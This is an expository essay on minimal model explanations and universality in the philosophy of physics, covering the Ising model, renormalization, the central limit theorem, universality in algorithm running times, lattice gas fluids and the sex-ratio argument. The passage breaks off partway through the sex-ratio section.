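# Minimal model explanation and universality: understanding collective behaviour without knowing the components

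## What does it mean to explain a behaviour by showing which details do not matter?

A minimal model explanation accounts for a system's large-scale behaviour, or macrobehaviour, by showing that most facts about the system's parts make no difference to it. Examples of macrobehaviour include the flow of water through a pipe, the magnetism of an iron bar and the price level in a market. A minimal model is a caricature of the system that keeps only what is needed to reproduce the macrobehaviour. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice described such explanations in 2014. They based their account on the physics of phase transitions, where very different materials behave alike, even quantitatively.

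### Fluids and magnets

A phase transition is a change in the overall state of a material as some condition, usually temperature, varies. For example, water boils, and a magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough. Liquid water and its vapour can coexist in a sealed vessel, but as the temperature and pressure rise, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour becomes denser. The difference between them disappears at 647 kelvin and a little over two hundred times atmospheric pressure, which is called water's critical point. Carbon dioxide's critical point is at about 304 kelvin and a third of that pressure.

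To compare such transitions physicists use an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and not on the other. For a fluid it is the density of the liquid minus the density of the vapour. For a magnet it is the net magnetization, the surplus of atomic magnets (spins) that point one way over those that point the other. Just below the critical temperature Tc, both quantities follow a power law:

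order parameter ∝ t^β, where t = |T − Tc| / Tc

The power β is a critical exponent, which determines how fast the order parameter falls to zero as the material nears its critical point. If β is about one third, bringing a fluid eight times closer to its critical temperature roughly halves the density difference. If β were one eighth, the same step would reduce the difference by less than a quarter.

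The exponent β hardly seems to depend on the molecules, although the critical temperature does. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, recalls a plot that the chemist E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945. Guggenheim divided each fluid's density and temperature by their critical values, and the data for eight different fluids fell on a single curve. The agreement between fluids and magnets is more surprising, because a fluid has no spins and the atoms of a magnet stay where they are. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, stresses that the transition in a uniaxial magnet, whose spins can point only up or down along a single axis, has the same critical exponents as the transition between liquid and gas.

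Universality means that systems with very different components show the same large-scale behaviour. In 1971 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that phase transitions fall into a small number of classes, determined by the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter (for instance, whether it can point only up or down, or in any direction). Kadanoff wrote that within a class "only the names of the variables are changed."

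Agreement between measured exponents is weaker evidence for a shared universality class than it may seem, because different classes can have similar exponents. Batterman cites Kadanoff's 1971 values of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for a simple model of a three-dimensional magnet, and puts them all in one class, within experimental error. But the order parameter of superfluid helium has two components, while that of an ordinary fluid has one. By Kadanoff's own criterion, helium therefore belongs in a different class, and physicists now place it in one with a similar exponent. For fluids and uniaxial magnets, better measurements and calculations have converged, which supports putting them in the same class. They share exponents, but their critical temperatures still differ, and universality does not predict those temperatures.

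### The Ising model

The simple magnet in Kadanoff's comparison is the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed in the early 1920s. It consists of a regular grid with a spin s at every site, and each spin has the value +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy function, or Hamiltonian, is

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites and the second over all single sites. With coupling J, a pair of neighbouring spins that agree contributes −J to the energy and a pair that disagree contributes +J, so when J is positive, disagreement raises the energy by 2J. The field h favours one direction for every spin, regardless of its neighbours.

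Heat works against this order. At temperature T, the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−H/kT), where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Consider one spin on a flat square grid whose four neighbours all point up, with no field. Its energy is −4J if it points up and +4J if it points down, so the odds in favour of up are exp(8J/kT) to 1. When kT is 2J, the odds are about 55 to 1, and a majority, once it exists, sustains itself across the grid. When kT is 8J, the odds are less than 3 to 1, so local agreement fades over a short distance and the grid has no net direction. The critical point for this grid lies between these two values, at kT ≈ 2.27J.

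This model describes iron very poorly. It contains no electrons and no moving atoms, and its forces stop at the nearest neighbour. Yet it gives the right exponents for both iron and fluids. To represent a fluid, "up" is read as a small cell of space that holds a molecule and "down" as an empty cell. The coupling then represents the attraction between molecules, and the field represents the chemical potential, which governs how readily molecules enter the region. Some features of the model do matter, such as the number of dimensions. β is exactly 1/8 on a flat grid and about 0.33 on a three-dimensional one, so a thin magnetic film and a solid block of the same substance can belong to different universality classes.

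The physicist Michael Fisher concluded that deriving the Ising model from quantum mechanics would be no great success. "Indeed, for which physical system would one be 'deriving' it?" he asked, in a passage Goldenfeld (2023) quotes with approval in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*. The model applies to alloys as well as to magnets and fluids, and Goldenfeld adds the examples of nerve cells in the retina and the yearly nut crop of pistachio trees. In uses this far from physics, J stands for how strongly a component follows its neighbours, and h for how strongly it favours one state regardless of them.

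### Why this strut buckled, and why struts buckle

Batterman uses an engineering example, reported by McKenna (2021) in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, to introduce the question of what would count as explaining the agreement between fluids and magnets. A strut is a slender column with a load pressing along its length. If the load is large enough, the strut buckles, bowing out sideways. Someone who asks why it buckled may want to know why this strut gave way at this moment, or why struts in general buckle at a critical load.

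The general behaviour has a well-known formula. For a strut whose ends are free to rotate, the critical load, as a Princeton University page gives it, is

F = π²EI / L²

where L is the length, I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section, and E is Young's modulus, a measure of the material's stiffness. Twice the length means a quarter of the load. A steel ruler thirty centimetres long, twenty-five millimetres wide and one millimetre thick should buckle at about 45 newtons, the weight of four or five kilograms.

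A real ruler will not do exactly this. Seffen (2022) points out in *When Buckling Occurs* that real struts are never perfectly straight, so the ideal load can't be reached in practice. Explaining why a particular ruler bent to the left requires the details that the formula leaves out, such as its slight initial bow, the off-centre push of a thumb, or perhaps a flaw in the steel.

Suppose someone wrote down, atom by atom, the complete causal history of every strut that ever buckled. Each history would explain its own case, but the whole collection might not explain why struts buckle at a critical load, because it need not mention that the histories could have differed in almost every respect with the same result. A similar question is why, in the formula, buckling depends on the atoms only through a single number, E. Batterman makes the point with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the drops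 in one shower may help to explain one rainbow, but a list of such explanations, however long, arguably does not explain how the same spacing of the bows can recur in showers whose drops differ.

Franklin disagrees with Batterman about much of the physics but accepts this distinction. He illustrates it with a traveller who finds that in every house of a foreign country the youngest child sleeps with the head lower than the feet. One family says this makes the child taller, another that it makes the child more intelligent, and another that it keeps the head cool. Each answer may be true for that family, but the traveller will still want to know why they all do it. Franklin argues that the separate explanations are compatible with the agreement being a coincidence, whereas an explanation of the agreement has to rule that possibility out.

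Some philosophers deny that a full causal account falls short. Peter Railton developed the view that every good explanation conveys part of an "ideal explanatory text", the complete law-based story of how an event came about, and that conveying more of this text always makes an explanation better. Cohnitz, in *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, defends this view against another of Batterman's examples, the chaos game. The player starts at one corner of a triangle with numbered corners, rolls a three-sided die, moves halfway towards the corner whose number comes up, draws a dot at the new position, and rolls again from there. After many rolls the dots form a nest of triangles within triangles, and practically every run of the game produces the same figure. The physics of each roll explains each dot, and so explains the picture from one run. To explain why the figure recurs, Batterman uses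 a theorem of probability, the strong law of large numbers. It implies that if the rolls are independent, the sequences that fail to produce the figure have a total probability of zero.

Cohnitz objects that Batterman's official scheme for such explanations ends in a statement about one system, so by Batterman's own standard it explains only another single case. This is a fair objection to the scheme, but it does less to undermine the distinction, because the theorem covers almost all sequences at once and a history of particular rolls does not.

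### How a detail drops out

A pendulum illustrates how to show that a detail does not matter. Hooker, in a review of Batterman's book *The Devil in the Details*, uses it as a simple case of universality. For every pendulum with a light arm, swinging through a small angle, the time each full swing takes depends on the length of the arm and the strength of gravity. To see why the mass of the bob does not matter, suppose that this time could depend only on the length l (in metres), the gravitational acceleration g (in metres per second squared) and the mass m (in kilograms). The formula must give an answer in seconds. The square root of l/g is in seconds, but no formula that also contains m can be, because neither l nor g has kilograms to cancel those in m. So the time is a fixed number times √(l/g), and a one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing there and back whether the bob is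 lead or wood.

Unlike an experiment with a hundred bobs, this argument covers bobs that nobody has made and shows the conditions under which it holds. The angle begins to matter if the swings are wide, and the distribution of the arm's mass matters if the arm is heavy. Hooker describes the usual method as asymptotic, which means letting some quantity (here the angle of swing) become very small and seeing which facts drop out of the equations. Batterman's book gives the impression that this is the only principled way to explain universal behaviour. Hooker doubts that showing a detail is irrelevant always requires taking a limit, and points out that conservation of energy by itself makes many facts about a system's motion redundant.

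Matching units will not explain the critical exponents of a fluid, because near the critical point every scale between the molecule and the vessel plays a part. There are fluctuations of every size, with droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour. Physicists developed the renormalization group to handle this. They average repeatedly over small groups of components and track which differences between systems survive. Fisher wrote in 1983 that even if a large enough computer solved the quantum equations for a fluid and gave the right exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

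### From physics to philosophy

*Renormalization for Philosophers* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2014) credits the modern approach to renormalization, developed between 1965 and 1975, chiefly to Kenneth Wilson, Kadanoff and Fisher. It began in 1965, when Benjamin Widom showed that the magnetization near a critical point depends on a single combination of the field and the temperature, rather than on each separately. Kadanoff explained this a year later by treating blocks of spins as if they were single spins, and Wilson turned the idea into a general method. Butterfield and Bouatta find the approach philosophically interesting because it explains a feature of a whole class of theories, whereas philosophers had mostly thought about explaining one event or one law.

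The method came with advice about modelling. Fisher compared a good model to a political cartoon, which makes its subject recognizable in a few strokes. In a 1992 textbook, Goldenfeld told students to start from the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics." He has since explained that more realism would not improve a minimal model. Added detail makes the calculation harder without changing the universal quantities, though it does help in calculating others, such as the temperature at which a particular metal becomes superconducting.

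Batterman brought these ideas into the philosophy of science in several works from 2000 onwards, and even critics such as Franklin and Robertson, in *A Middle Way* (2022), credit Batterman with much of the attention philosophers have paid to them. The question has stayed much the same. In *Autonomy of Theories* (2017), Batterman asks how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave almost identically at large ones, and how fluid mechanics can succeed so well when its equations make no reference to molecules. Butterfield and Bouatta see less novelty in this. They argue that universality is what philosophers have long known as multiple realizability, the fact that one higher-level property can have many different physical bases, and that it is compatible with higher-level theories following from lower-level ones. Goldenfeld considers the matter closed because minimal modelling is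 what physicists do, but this practice does not settle whether minimal modelling is a distinct kind of explanation.

### Systems of algorithms

The same models are already used well beyond physics. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* notes that ecologists and statistical physicists often use one model for systems whose causes they know to be drastically different, and asks what makes that safe. The question is pressing for systems of interacting algorithms, such as financial markets and online marketplaces, which may contain thousands of programs written by rival firms on different principles. The firms have good reason to keep their code secret and they replace it often, so a complete inventory would be hard to get and soon out of date. If the price level, or the tendency of the whole system to move suddenly in one direction, depended only on a few features such as how strongly the programs follow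 one another, a regulator could understand it without the inventory. But physicists can ignore the differences between molecules because those differences have been shown not to affect the large-scale behaviour, and a market's resemblance to a grid of spins does not show the same for its programs.

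## How does renormalization separate details that matter from details that do not?

In each round of renormalization, physicists replace small groups of components with a summary (coarse-graining), then shrink the result to the original scale. If a difference between two systems fades from round to round, it cannot affect their large-scale behaviour, but if it grows, it will eventually dominate that behaviour.

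### Averaging over blocks

For the Ising model on a flat grid with no field, only the ratio of coupling to temperature, K = J/kT, matters, and its critical value is about 0.44. Di Carlo (2024), in *Monte Carlo, blocking, and inference*, describes one round of renormalization in two steps. The first step divides the grid into square blocks, b sites wide, and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins point, with a random choice if they tie. Neighbouring block spins are now b sites apart, so the second step shrinks the grid by a factor of b to put them one site apart again. The next round starts from this new grid.

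The new grid usually has a different energy function. Even if the original spins interacted only with their nearest neighbours, two block spins that touch at a corner will generally interact too, so one coupling is not enough to describe the system. Physicists work in a space of possible systems, with one axis for the coupling between nearest neighbours, another for the coupling between next-nearest neighbours, and so on. Every energy function is a point in this space. Each round moves the point, and its path over many rounds is the renormalization flow.

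If the couplings are weak, the block spins look more random after every round, and the point moves towards zero coupling. If they are strong, the blocks become more uniform, and the point moves towards infinite coupling. A system exactly at its critical point instead flows to a fixed point, which has finite couplings that another round leaves unchanged. The starting points that lead there make up the fixed point's basin of attraction. A grid with only nearest-neighbour coupling and a grid whose spins also couple to their next-nearest neighbours can start far apart in the space, but if each is at its own critical point, both flow to the same fixed point.

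Strictly, a universality class is the set of all systems that flow to the same fixed point and so share critical exponents. Many writers use the term more broadly, for any systems that share a large-scale behaviour, regardless of how anyone established this. Even in physics, it is hard to prove that real materials flow to the same fixed point, and Franklin doubts that calculations with blocks explain universality at all.

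### Growing and shrinking differences

Close to a fixed point, one round acts on small differences in a simple way. Write δ for the list of differences between a system's couplings and those of the fixed point. To a good approximation, each new difference is a weighted sum of the old ones:

δ′ₐ ≈ Σ Tₐ꜀ δ꜀

where Tₐ꜀ is the rate at which the new coupling a changes with the old coupling c. The round mixes the differences together, but certain combinations of them, which Franklin calls scaling variables, are only multiplied by a number λ. These numbers are the eigenvalues of T.

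Each round multiplies a difference by λ again, so even an eigenvalue close to 1 has a large effect after many rounds. Over fifty rounds, an eigenvalue of 1.1 magnifies a difference more than a hundredfold, and an eigenvalue of 0.9 reduces it to about half a per cent of its original size. Details with eigenvalues above 1 are called relevant, and those with eigenvalues below 1 are called irrelevant. A detail with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 is marginal, and the linear approximation is not enough to determine whether it grows or shrinks.

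Larger blocks produce larger changes per round, so physicists usually write λ = b^y and quote y, which does not depend on the block size. A relevant detail has a positive y. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, gives the values for the flat Ising model. Only two details are relevant, the distance from the critical temperature (y = 1) and the field (y = 15/8). With blocks two sites wide, each round doubles the distance from the critical temperature and multiplies the field by about 3.7. Everything else is irrelevant, including whether the grid is made of squares, triangles or hexagons.

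These two numbers also determine the critical exponents, including β, the exponent for the magnetization m. The total pull of a weak field on a block must be the same before and after averaging. Before averaging, it is h b² m, where h is the field and b² is the number of spins in the block. Afterwards, the block is one spin with magnetization m′ in a field of b^(15/8) h, so m = b^(−1/8) m′. Now suppose the system starts at a small relative distance t from its critical temperature, and repeated averaging shrinks the grid by a total factor of 1/t. Because y = 1 for temperature, this brings the system to a fixed distance from the critical point, where m′ has a fixed value however small t was. So m is proportional to t^(1/8), which gives β = 1/8 without using the shape of the grid.

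### The central limit theorem as a fixed point

The full calculation for a magnet is difficult, but for sums of independent quantities it takes only a few lines. Let X be the random output of one component, such as the number of shares a program buys or sells. Take two independent copies and form

X′ = (X₁ + X₂) / √2

Adding is the coarse-graining and dividing by √2 is the rescaling. The space of possible systems is now the space of probability distributions.

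A distribution's cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third, which underlies skewness, measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth, which underlies kurtosis, measures how common extreme values are compared with a Gaussian (a bell curve) of the same variance. Adding independent quantities adds their cumulants, and multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its n-th cumulant by cⁿ. One round therefore doubles the n-th cumulant and divides it by 2^(n/2), which multiplies it by 2^(1 − n/2) overall.

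| Cumulant | Factor per round | After ten rounds (1,024 components) | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (mean) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 32 | relevant |
| 2nd (variance) | 1 | 1 | marginal |
| 3rd (skewness) | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/32 | irrelevant |
| 4th (kurtosis) | 1/2 | 1/1,024 | irrelevant |

If the mean is zero, every cumulant except the variance shrinks to zero, and the Gaussian is the only distribution with no other nonzero cumulants. The zero-mean Gaussian is therefore a fixed point, and by the central limit theorem its basin of attraction includes every zero-mean distribution with the same finite variance. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives the same factors as eigenvalues but lists the mean among the quantities that each round conserves, which the table shows is true only when the mean is zero.

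Because the mean grows with each round, a bias that is hard to detect in one component can determine how a large group behaves. Suppose that 1,024 trading programs each buy one unit with probability 0.51 and otherwise sell one, independently of each other. Telling this bias from chance by watching a single program would take about ten thousand trades. Each program has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of almost exactly 1, so after ten rounds the mean is 0.64 standard deviations above zero, and the group buys more than it sells a little under three times in four. After twenty rounds, with about a million programs, the mean is more than twenty standard deviations above zero, and the group practically never sells more than it buys. A tiny bias is a relevant detail if the components share it, just as a weak field is in the Ising model. If half the programs had an equal bias toward selling, the biases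 would cancel.

Irrelevant details can still be detectable in a finite system. If each component has a skewness of 2, the total of 1,024 components still has a skewness of 1/16. Considera and Mailybaev (2026) proved in *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* that the way such details fade is also universal for random walks, the paths that such sums trace as they grow. The leading corrections to a walk's limit take the same forms and shrink by the factors in the table, whatever the steps of the walk.

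Which details are relevant also depends on the rescaling. Dividing by 2 instead of √2 gives the average of the components and changes the factor to 2^(1 − n). The mean is then marginal and the variance irrelevant, so the average settles on a single value. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) treats this outcome as one of a family of fixed points that appear as the scaling changes. Someone asking about the average can therefore ignore the variance, which is essential for working out how much the total fluctuates.

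### Components that differ or depend on each other

A market's programs are not copies of one another, but the central limit theorem tolerates a good deal of variety. The Finnish mathematician Jarl Lindeberg gave a sufficient condition in 1922. Take independent components Xᵢ with mean zero and finite variances, and let s be the standard deviation of their total. Lindeberg's condition is that for every positive ε, however small,

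(1/s²) Σ E[Xᵢ², counted only when |Xᵢ| > εs] → 0

as the number of components grows, where E stands for the average. In other words, occasions on which a single component is large compared with the whole must contribute a vanishing share of the variance. The components may otherwise have any mixture of distributions. If there is a fixed limit on the size of every program's trades, and the total variance keeps growing, the condition holds automatically.

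It fails if one component dominates. Suppose the 1,024 programs no longer have any bias, and we add a single program that buys or sells 64 units at a time. The new program supplies four fifths of the variance, and the distribution of the total has two humps, around +64 and −64. Averaging over more of the small programs will not remove the humps as long as the large one keeps its share as the market grows.

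Sums of variables with infinite variance behave differently. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, uses the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. The total of N Cauchy variables has the same shape but is N times as wide, so the average of a thousand of them is no more predictable than one. If the probability of a value x falls off even more slowly, as 1/x^(1+μ) with μ below 1, the largest single contribution grows as fast as the total and dominates it however many components there are. Such sums belong to the basins of other fixed points, known as Lévy stable distributions. The details that matter for these are the exponent and lopsidedness of the tails, which survive in the limit, although lopsidedness is irrelevant in the Gaussian class.

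A common cause can be harder to notice. Suppose that 1 per cent of each program's variance comes from a signal that they all read, such as a news feed, and the rest is independent. With 1,024 programs of variance 1, the independent parts contribute about 1,014 to the variance of the total. The shared part contributes about 10,500, because its contribution grows with the square of the number of programs. The standard deviation of the total is more than three times what it would be without the signal, and in a large enough system the total's distribution takes the shape of the signal's. The signal acts as a shared bias that changes from one occasion to the next, so it grows by a factor of √2 in each round, as the mean does.

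The total can remain Gaussian even when the components interact. Jona-Lasinio uses a hierarchical model, in which components influence each other within pairs, then within pairs of pairs, and so on. If the components are Gaussian, the formulas imply that interaction multiplies the variance of the total by 1/(1 − K/K꜀), where K is the coupling strength and K꜀ is its critical value. At half the critical coupling the variance doubles, and at 99 per cent of it the variance is a hundred times as large, but the total is still Gaussian. At the critical coupling the variance grows faster than the number of components, so the total needs a different rescaling. In some versions of the model, the fourth-order details of the distribution then become relevant and lead to a limit that is not Gaussian, although the same details vanish in the limit when the components are independent. *From Qubit to Qubit*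 makes the general point that whether a detail is relevant depends on the fixed point and cannot be determined by inspecting the energy function.

### Testing whether a system belongs to a class

Outside a few models, nobody can calculate where a system flows, so researchers infer its class from measurements. The most direct evidence is agreement on several critical exponents at once. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class by ruling out values that would violate mathematical consistency conditions. They found a value of 0.62997 for ν, which governs how the range of correlations grows near the critical point. Their results also imply that β is about 0.326 and that γ, which describes how strongly a magnet responds to a weak field or a fluid to pressure, is about 1.237. Butterfield and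 Bouatta quote measured values close to these for a mixture of two organic liquids, with ν at 0.62 and γ at 1.24. The values they quote for nickel, 0.36 for β and 1.33 for γ, do not match, as expected, because nickel's spins can point in any direction and its order parameter therefore has a different symmetry.

A single exponent would separate the two classes less clearly. When t changes by a factor of ten, a power law with exponent 0.326 changes by a factor of 2.12, and one with exponent 0.36 by a factor of 2.29. A small error in the critical temperature could hide that difference.

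Finite-size scaling makes use of the fact that experiments and simulations have limited size. In a system of width L, correlations cannot extend further than L, so the transition is rounded off. Near the critical point the magnetization should follow

m = L^(−β/ν) F(t L^(1/ν))

where F is the same function for every size. In the flat Ising model β/ν is 1/8 and ν is 1. At the critical temperature, a grid 128 sites wide should therefore have about 84 per cent of the magnetization of a grid 32 sites wide. If a researcher plots m L^(β/ν) against t L^(1/ν), the curves for all sizes should fall on top of one another, which is called data collapse. Two systems of the same class should share F as well as the exponents, once each axis has been stretched to suit and provided the systems have the same overall shape and boundaries.

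A data collapse can look better than it is, because the researcher usually adjusts the exponents and the critical temperature to produce it. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* argues that the quality of a collapse should not be "left to the eyes of the beholder" and proposes a numerical score. In simulations of fluids among fixed obstacles, *Fluids with quenched disorder* (2010) found seemingly good collapses over a range of parameter values. *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011) reports collapses of similar quality for clearly different values of one exponent, and raises the possibility that collapses are not a reliable way to check exponents.

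Fitting a power law to one data set is weaker evidence still. Over a short range, many other curves look straight on logarithmic axes, including sums of ordinary exponential decays with different rates. Even a true power law need not come from a critical point. Universality concerns what would happen to the curve if the system were larger or its components were different, which a good fit does not show.

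*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more demanding test outside physics. Grokking is a delayed change in some neural networks, which first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. The networks learned to add numbers modulo a prime p, so that sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Bi and colleagues treated p as the size of the system and the fraction of examples used in training as the counterpart of temperature. They measured how far a network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns. As p grew, the change became sharper. Curves of a statistic designed to locate transitions, plotted for different values of p, crossed near the same training fraction, about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in a finer one. Fluctuations between runs fitted a power law in p better than a curve that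 levels off. These checks, any of which could have failed, support a real transition over a gradual change, though the comparison included only one simple form of gradual change. Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition or get reliable exponents by collapsing the curves for different p onto one, so they did not assign the networks to a universality class. The same caution applies to exponents measured in groups of language models.

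### Universal over what?

A claim of universality is incomplete unless it specifies what can vary without changing the result, such as a system's inputs, the rules by which its components interact, or the kinds of component. *Universality in Numerical Computations with Random Data* (Deift, Menon and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on the running times of algorithms that makes the difference between these easy to see.

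They built on earlier work with the QR algorithm, a standard way to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix (a square table of numbers). The experimenters in that work filled matrices with random numbers, ran the algorithm on each, and counted the steps it took to reach a set accuracy, called the halting time. Some matrices had entries from a Gaussian distribution. In others, each entry was equally likely to be one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. For each kind, they made forty histograms of halting times, covering a range of matrix sizes and accuracies, with about ten thousand matrices in each. After they subtracted the average halting time and divided by the standard deviation, all eighty histograms fell on nearly the same curve.

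Changing the distribution of the inputs did not change the curve here, but changing the eigenvalue algorithm did. Deift and Trogdon (2017) state in *Universality in numerical computation with random data* that the universality is "not with respect to the algorithms". The average and the standard deviation are not universal either, and someone who wants to know how long a computation will take needs these most.

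The inputs, too, could vary only within limits. The conjugate gradient method solves systems of linear equations, and Deift and colleagues tested it on matrices built from random tables with n rows and m columns. With m = 2n, the problems were so easy that the halting time took only ten to fifteen different values. With m = n, rounding errors dominated. A common curve appeared in a narrow range between the two, where m was n plus about twice the square root of n. However, GMRES, a related method, unexpectedly gave the same curve for matrices with no structure and for matrices from a physical boundary problem.

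In another test, a genetic algorithm searched for the best arrangement of points by randomly altering candidate solutions and keeping the best ones. Changing the distribution of the random alterations, which is part of the algorithm itself, did not change the curve. Changing the function being minimized produced a new curve.

For a few algorithms, universality in halting times has been proved as well as observed in experiments. Deift and Trogdon describe a proof for the Toda algorithm when it computes the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix. The halting time depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, and that gap was already known to have the same distribution for a wide range of random matrices. *Fifty Years of KdV* (2019) lists similar results for QR on a restricted set of matrices and for two simpler methods. These are universality classes only in the broad sense, since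 the proofs do not follow a renormalization flow to a fixed point. But the proofs identify which feature of the input matters, which is better evidence than a match between histograms. Deift and Trogdon also report that one curve fits both the times people take to compare two images and the times Google takes to search for English and Turkish words. Without a shared mechanism, this match is much weaker evidence, because many distributions with a single hump and a longer right tail look alike once they are rescaled to the same average and spread.

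One test in the 2014 study does involve interacting components. In the Curie–Weiss model, every component is in state +1 or −1 and responds to the average state M of the group. A component in state x flips at a rate of exp(−1.3 x M), so it tends to join the majority. The group starts evenly divided and has "decided" when M reaches 0.5 or −0.5. Deift and colleagues replaced M in the flipping rule with M − M³/5 and then with M + M⁸, and the distribution of decision times kept its shape. They concluded that reasonable changes to the rule do not seem to matter. But each run stops once the group has decided, and until then the first change alters the response by at most 5 per cent and the second by less than 1 per cent, so the three rules are nearly the same over the range tested. All the components in a run also follow a single rule, whereas the programs in a market follow many different ones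 at once.

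## What do Batterman and Rice say makes a minimal model explanatory?

A model can reproduce a system's behaviour almost perfectly without explaining it. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a minimal model becomes explanatory through a further argument about a class of systems that includes both the model and its targets. This argument shows that the details in which members of the class differ are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour. On this view, any features the model shares with real systems are not what makes it explanatory.

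### Common features accounts

Batterman and Rice argue against what they call common features accounts, on which a model explains because it accurately represents certain features of its target. Philosophers who hold such views disagree about which features matter. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who write about neuroscience, require a model's variables to correspond to the parts and activities of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Michael Strevens requires accuracy only about causes that make a difference to the outcome. A model may distort the other causes, and the distortion helps to show that they are irrelevant. Michael Weisberg similarly describes "minimalist" models that contain only the factors that make a difference.

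Christopher Pincock holds that a mathematical model can explain by sharing an abstract structure with its target, whether or not it identifies causes. The standard example is the puzzle of whether someone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The walk is impossible because each of the city's four areas of land has an odd number of bridges, and a diagram with four points for the areas and seven lines for the bridges captures everything that matters.

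According to Batterman and Rice, these accounts run together two questions: how accurate a model has to be, and in virtue of what it explains. A photograph of a buckled strut is accurate about the strut's shape, but does not explain why it buckled. Defenders of common features accounts can reply that the photograph captures the wrong features. Batterman and Rice think that even the right ones would not be enough. Suppose a model and a hundred different fluids behave alike, and someone lists the features they all share. An explanation of their common behaviour would still have to answer three questions:

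- Q1. Why are the shared features necessary for the behaviour?
- Q2. Why do the remaining details, which the model omits or gets wrong, make no difference to it?
- Q3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

The list of shared features answers none of these three questions. Batterman and Rice conclude that the explanation comes from what does answer them, which is identifying which systems belong to the class and why. This conclusion depends on treating the three answers as part of the explanation of the behaviour. Someone could instead hold that the shared features explain the behaviour and the answers explain something further, and Marc Lange's objections rely on this possibility.

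### A fluid on a grid

Their first case is the lattice gas automaton, a toy fluid that Goldenfeld and Kadanoff had used in 1999 to illustrate minimal models. Identical particles occupy a grid on which every point has six neighbours. Each particle points towards one of these neighbours, and no two particles at the same point can share a direction. At each step, every particle first moves to the neighbour it points at. Then, if the velocities of the particles at a point add up to zero, those particles all turn by 60 degrees. Two particles that meet head-on therefore leave along a different line. A point has 64 possible states, and this collision rule changes only eight of them.

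Real molecules attract each other and move at many speeds in every direction. Yet the toy particles flow like a liquid if we average their velocities over large regions and many steps. When something pushes them along a channel with rough walls, their average speed rises along a parabola from zero at the walls to a maximum in the middle. Kadanoff and two colleagues confirmed this profile in simulations published in 1989. Water and glycerine have the same profile when they flow slowly through a narrow channel.

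The parabola follows from a balance of momentum. Let the walls be a distance w apart, and let a steady force G push on each unit of volume. In a steady flow, a thin layer of fluid gains as much momentum from the push as it loses to the layers beside it. If the drag between layers is proportional to how quickly the speed u changes from one to the next, with a constant η (the viscosity), then

η d²u/dy² = −G, so u = (G/2η) y (w − y)

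where y is the distance from one wall. A quarter of the way across, any such fluid moves at three quarters of its top speed. The molecules affect the flow only through η, much as the atoms of a strut affect its buckling only through Young's modulus.

Batterman and Rice list three features that the toy fluid shares with real ones. Particles affect only their near neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same in every direction (symmetry). To see why symmetry is necessary, suppose the grid were square, with four directions of movement, and head-on pairs turned by 90 degrees. A particle moving along the channel would stay in its row until it collided, and a particle crossing between rows would carry no momentum along the channel. Each row would therefore keep its forward momentum, so the walls could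 not slow the middle rows and no parabola would form. With six directions, some particles travel at 60 degrees to the channel and carry forward momentum from row to row.

Batterman and Rice answer Q2 with the renormalization group. In their account, repeated averaging takes real fluids, merely possible fluids and the lattice gas to the same fixed point, so they all belong to one universality class. The features its members still share are locality, conservation and symmetry, which Batterman and Rice say are discovered as a by-product of working out the limits of the class. The lattice gas can explain the flow of water because it belongs to this class.

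The physics of the lattice gas supports this picture less well than the physics of magnets does. Physicists usually derive the gas's fluid equations by following the averages of conserved quantities, assuming that particles are nearly uncorrelated before they collide. They do not need to calculate a flow to a fixed point. The derivation assumes conservation and symmetry, so it is hard to see them as its by-products. The obvious answer to Q3, that real molecules conserve momentum because they all obey the same laws of mechanics, does not involve averaging.

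### Equal numbers of males and females

The second case comes from evolutionary biology. Most species with separate sexes produce about as many males as females, although they determine sex in very different ways. The geneticist Ronald Fisher (not the physicist Michael Fisher) gave the best-known explanation in 1930. If every offspring has one father and one mother, the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If males are rarer, a male has more offspring on average than a female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The same reasoning applies if females are rarer.

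Fisher saw that what selection equalizes is the parents' spending on each sex, which means equal numbers only if sons and daughters cost the same. Suppose that all parents have the same budget, that one parent spends a share x of it on sons, and that the population as a whole spends a share X. Compared with the average parent, this one will have

W = ½ [ x/X + (1 − x)/(1 − X) ]

times as many grandchildren. The first term counts grandchildren through sons and the second through daughters. If X is below one half, the parent does best to spend everything on sons, and if X is above one half, everything on daughters. Selection therefore pushes X towards one half. If a son costs C_M and a daughter costs C_F, equal spending means that the number of sons times C_M equals the number of daughters times C_F. So

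male share of offspring = C_F / (C_M + C_F)

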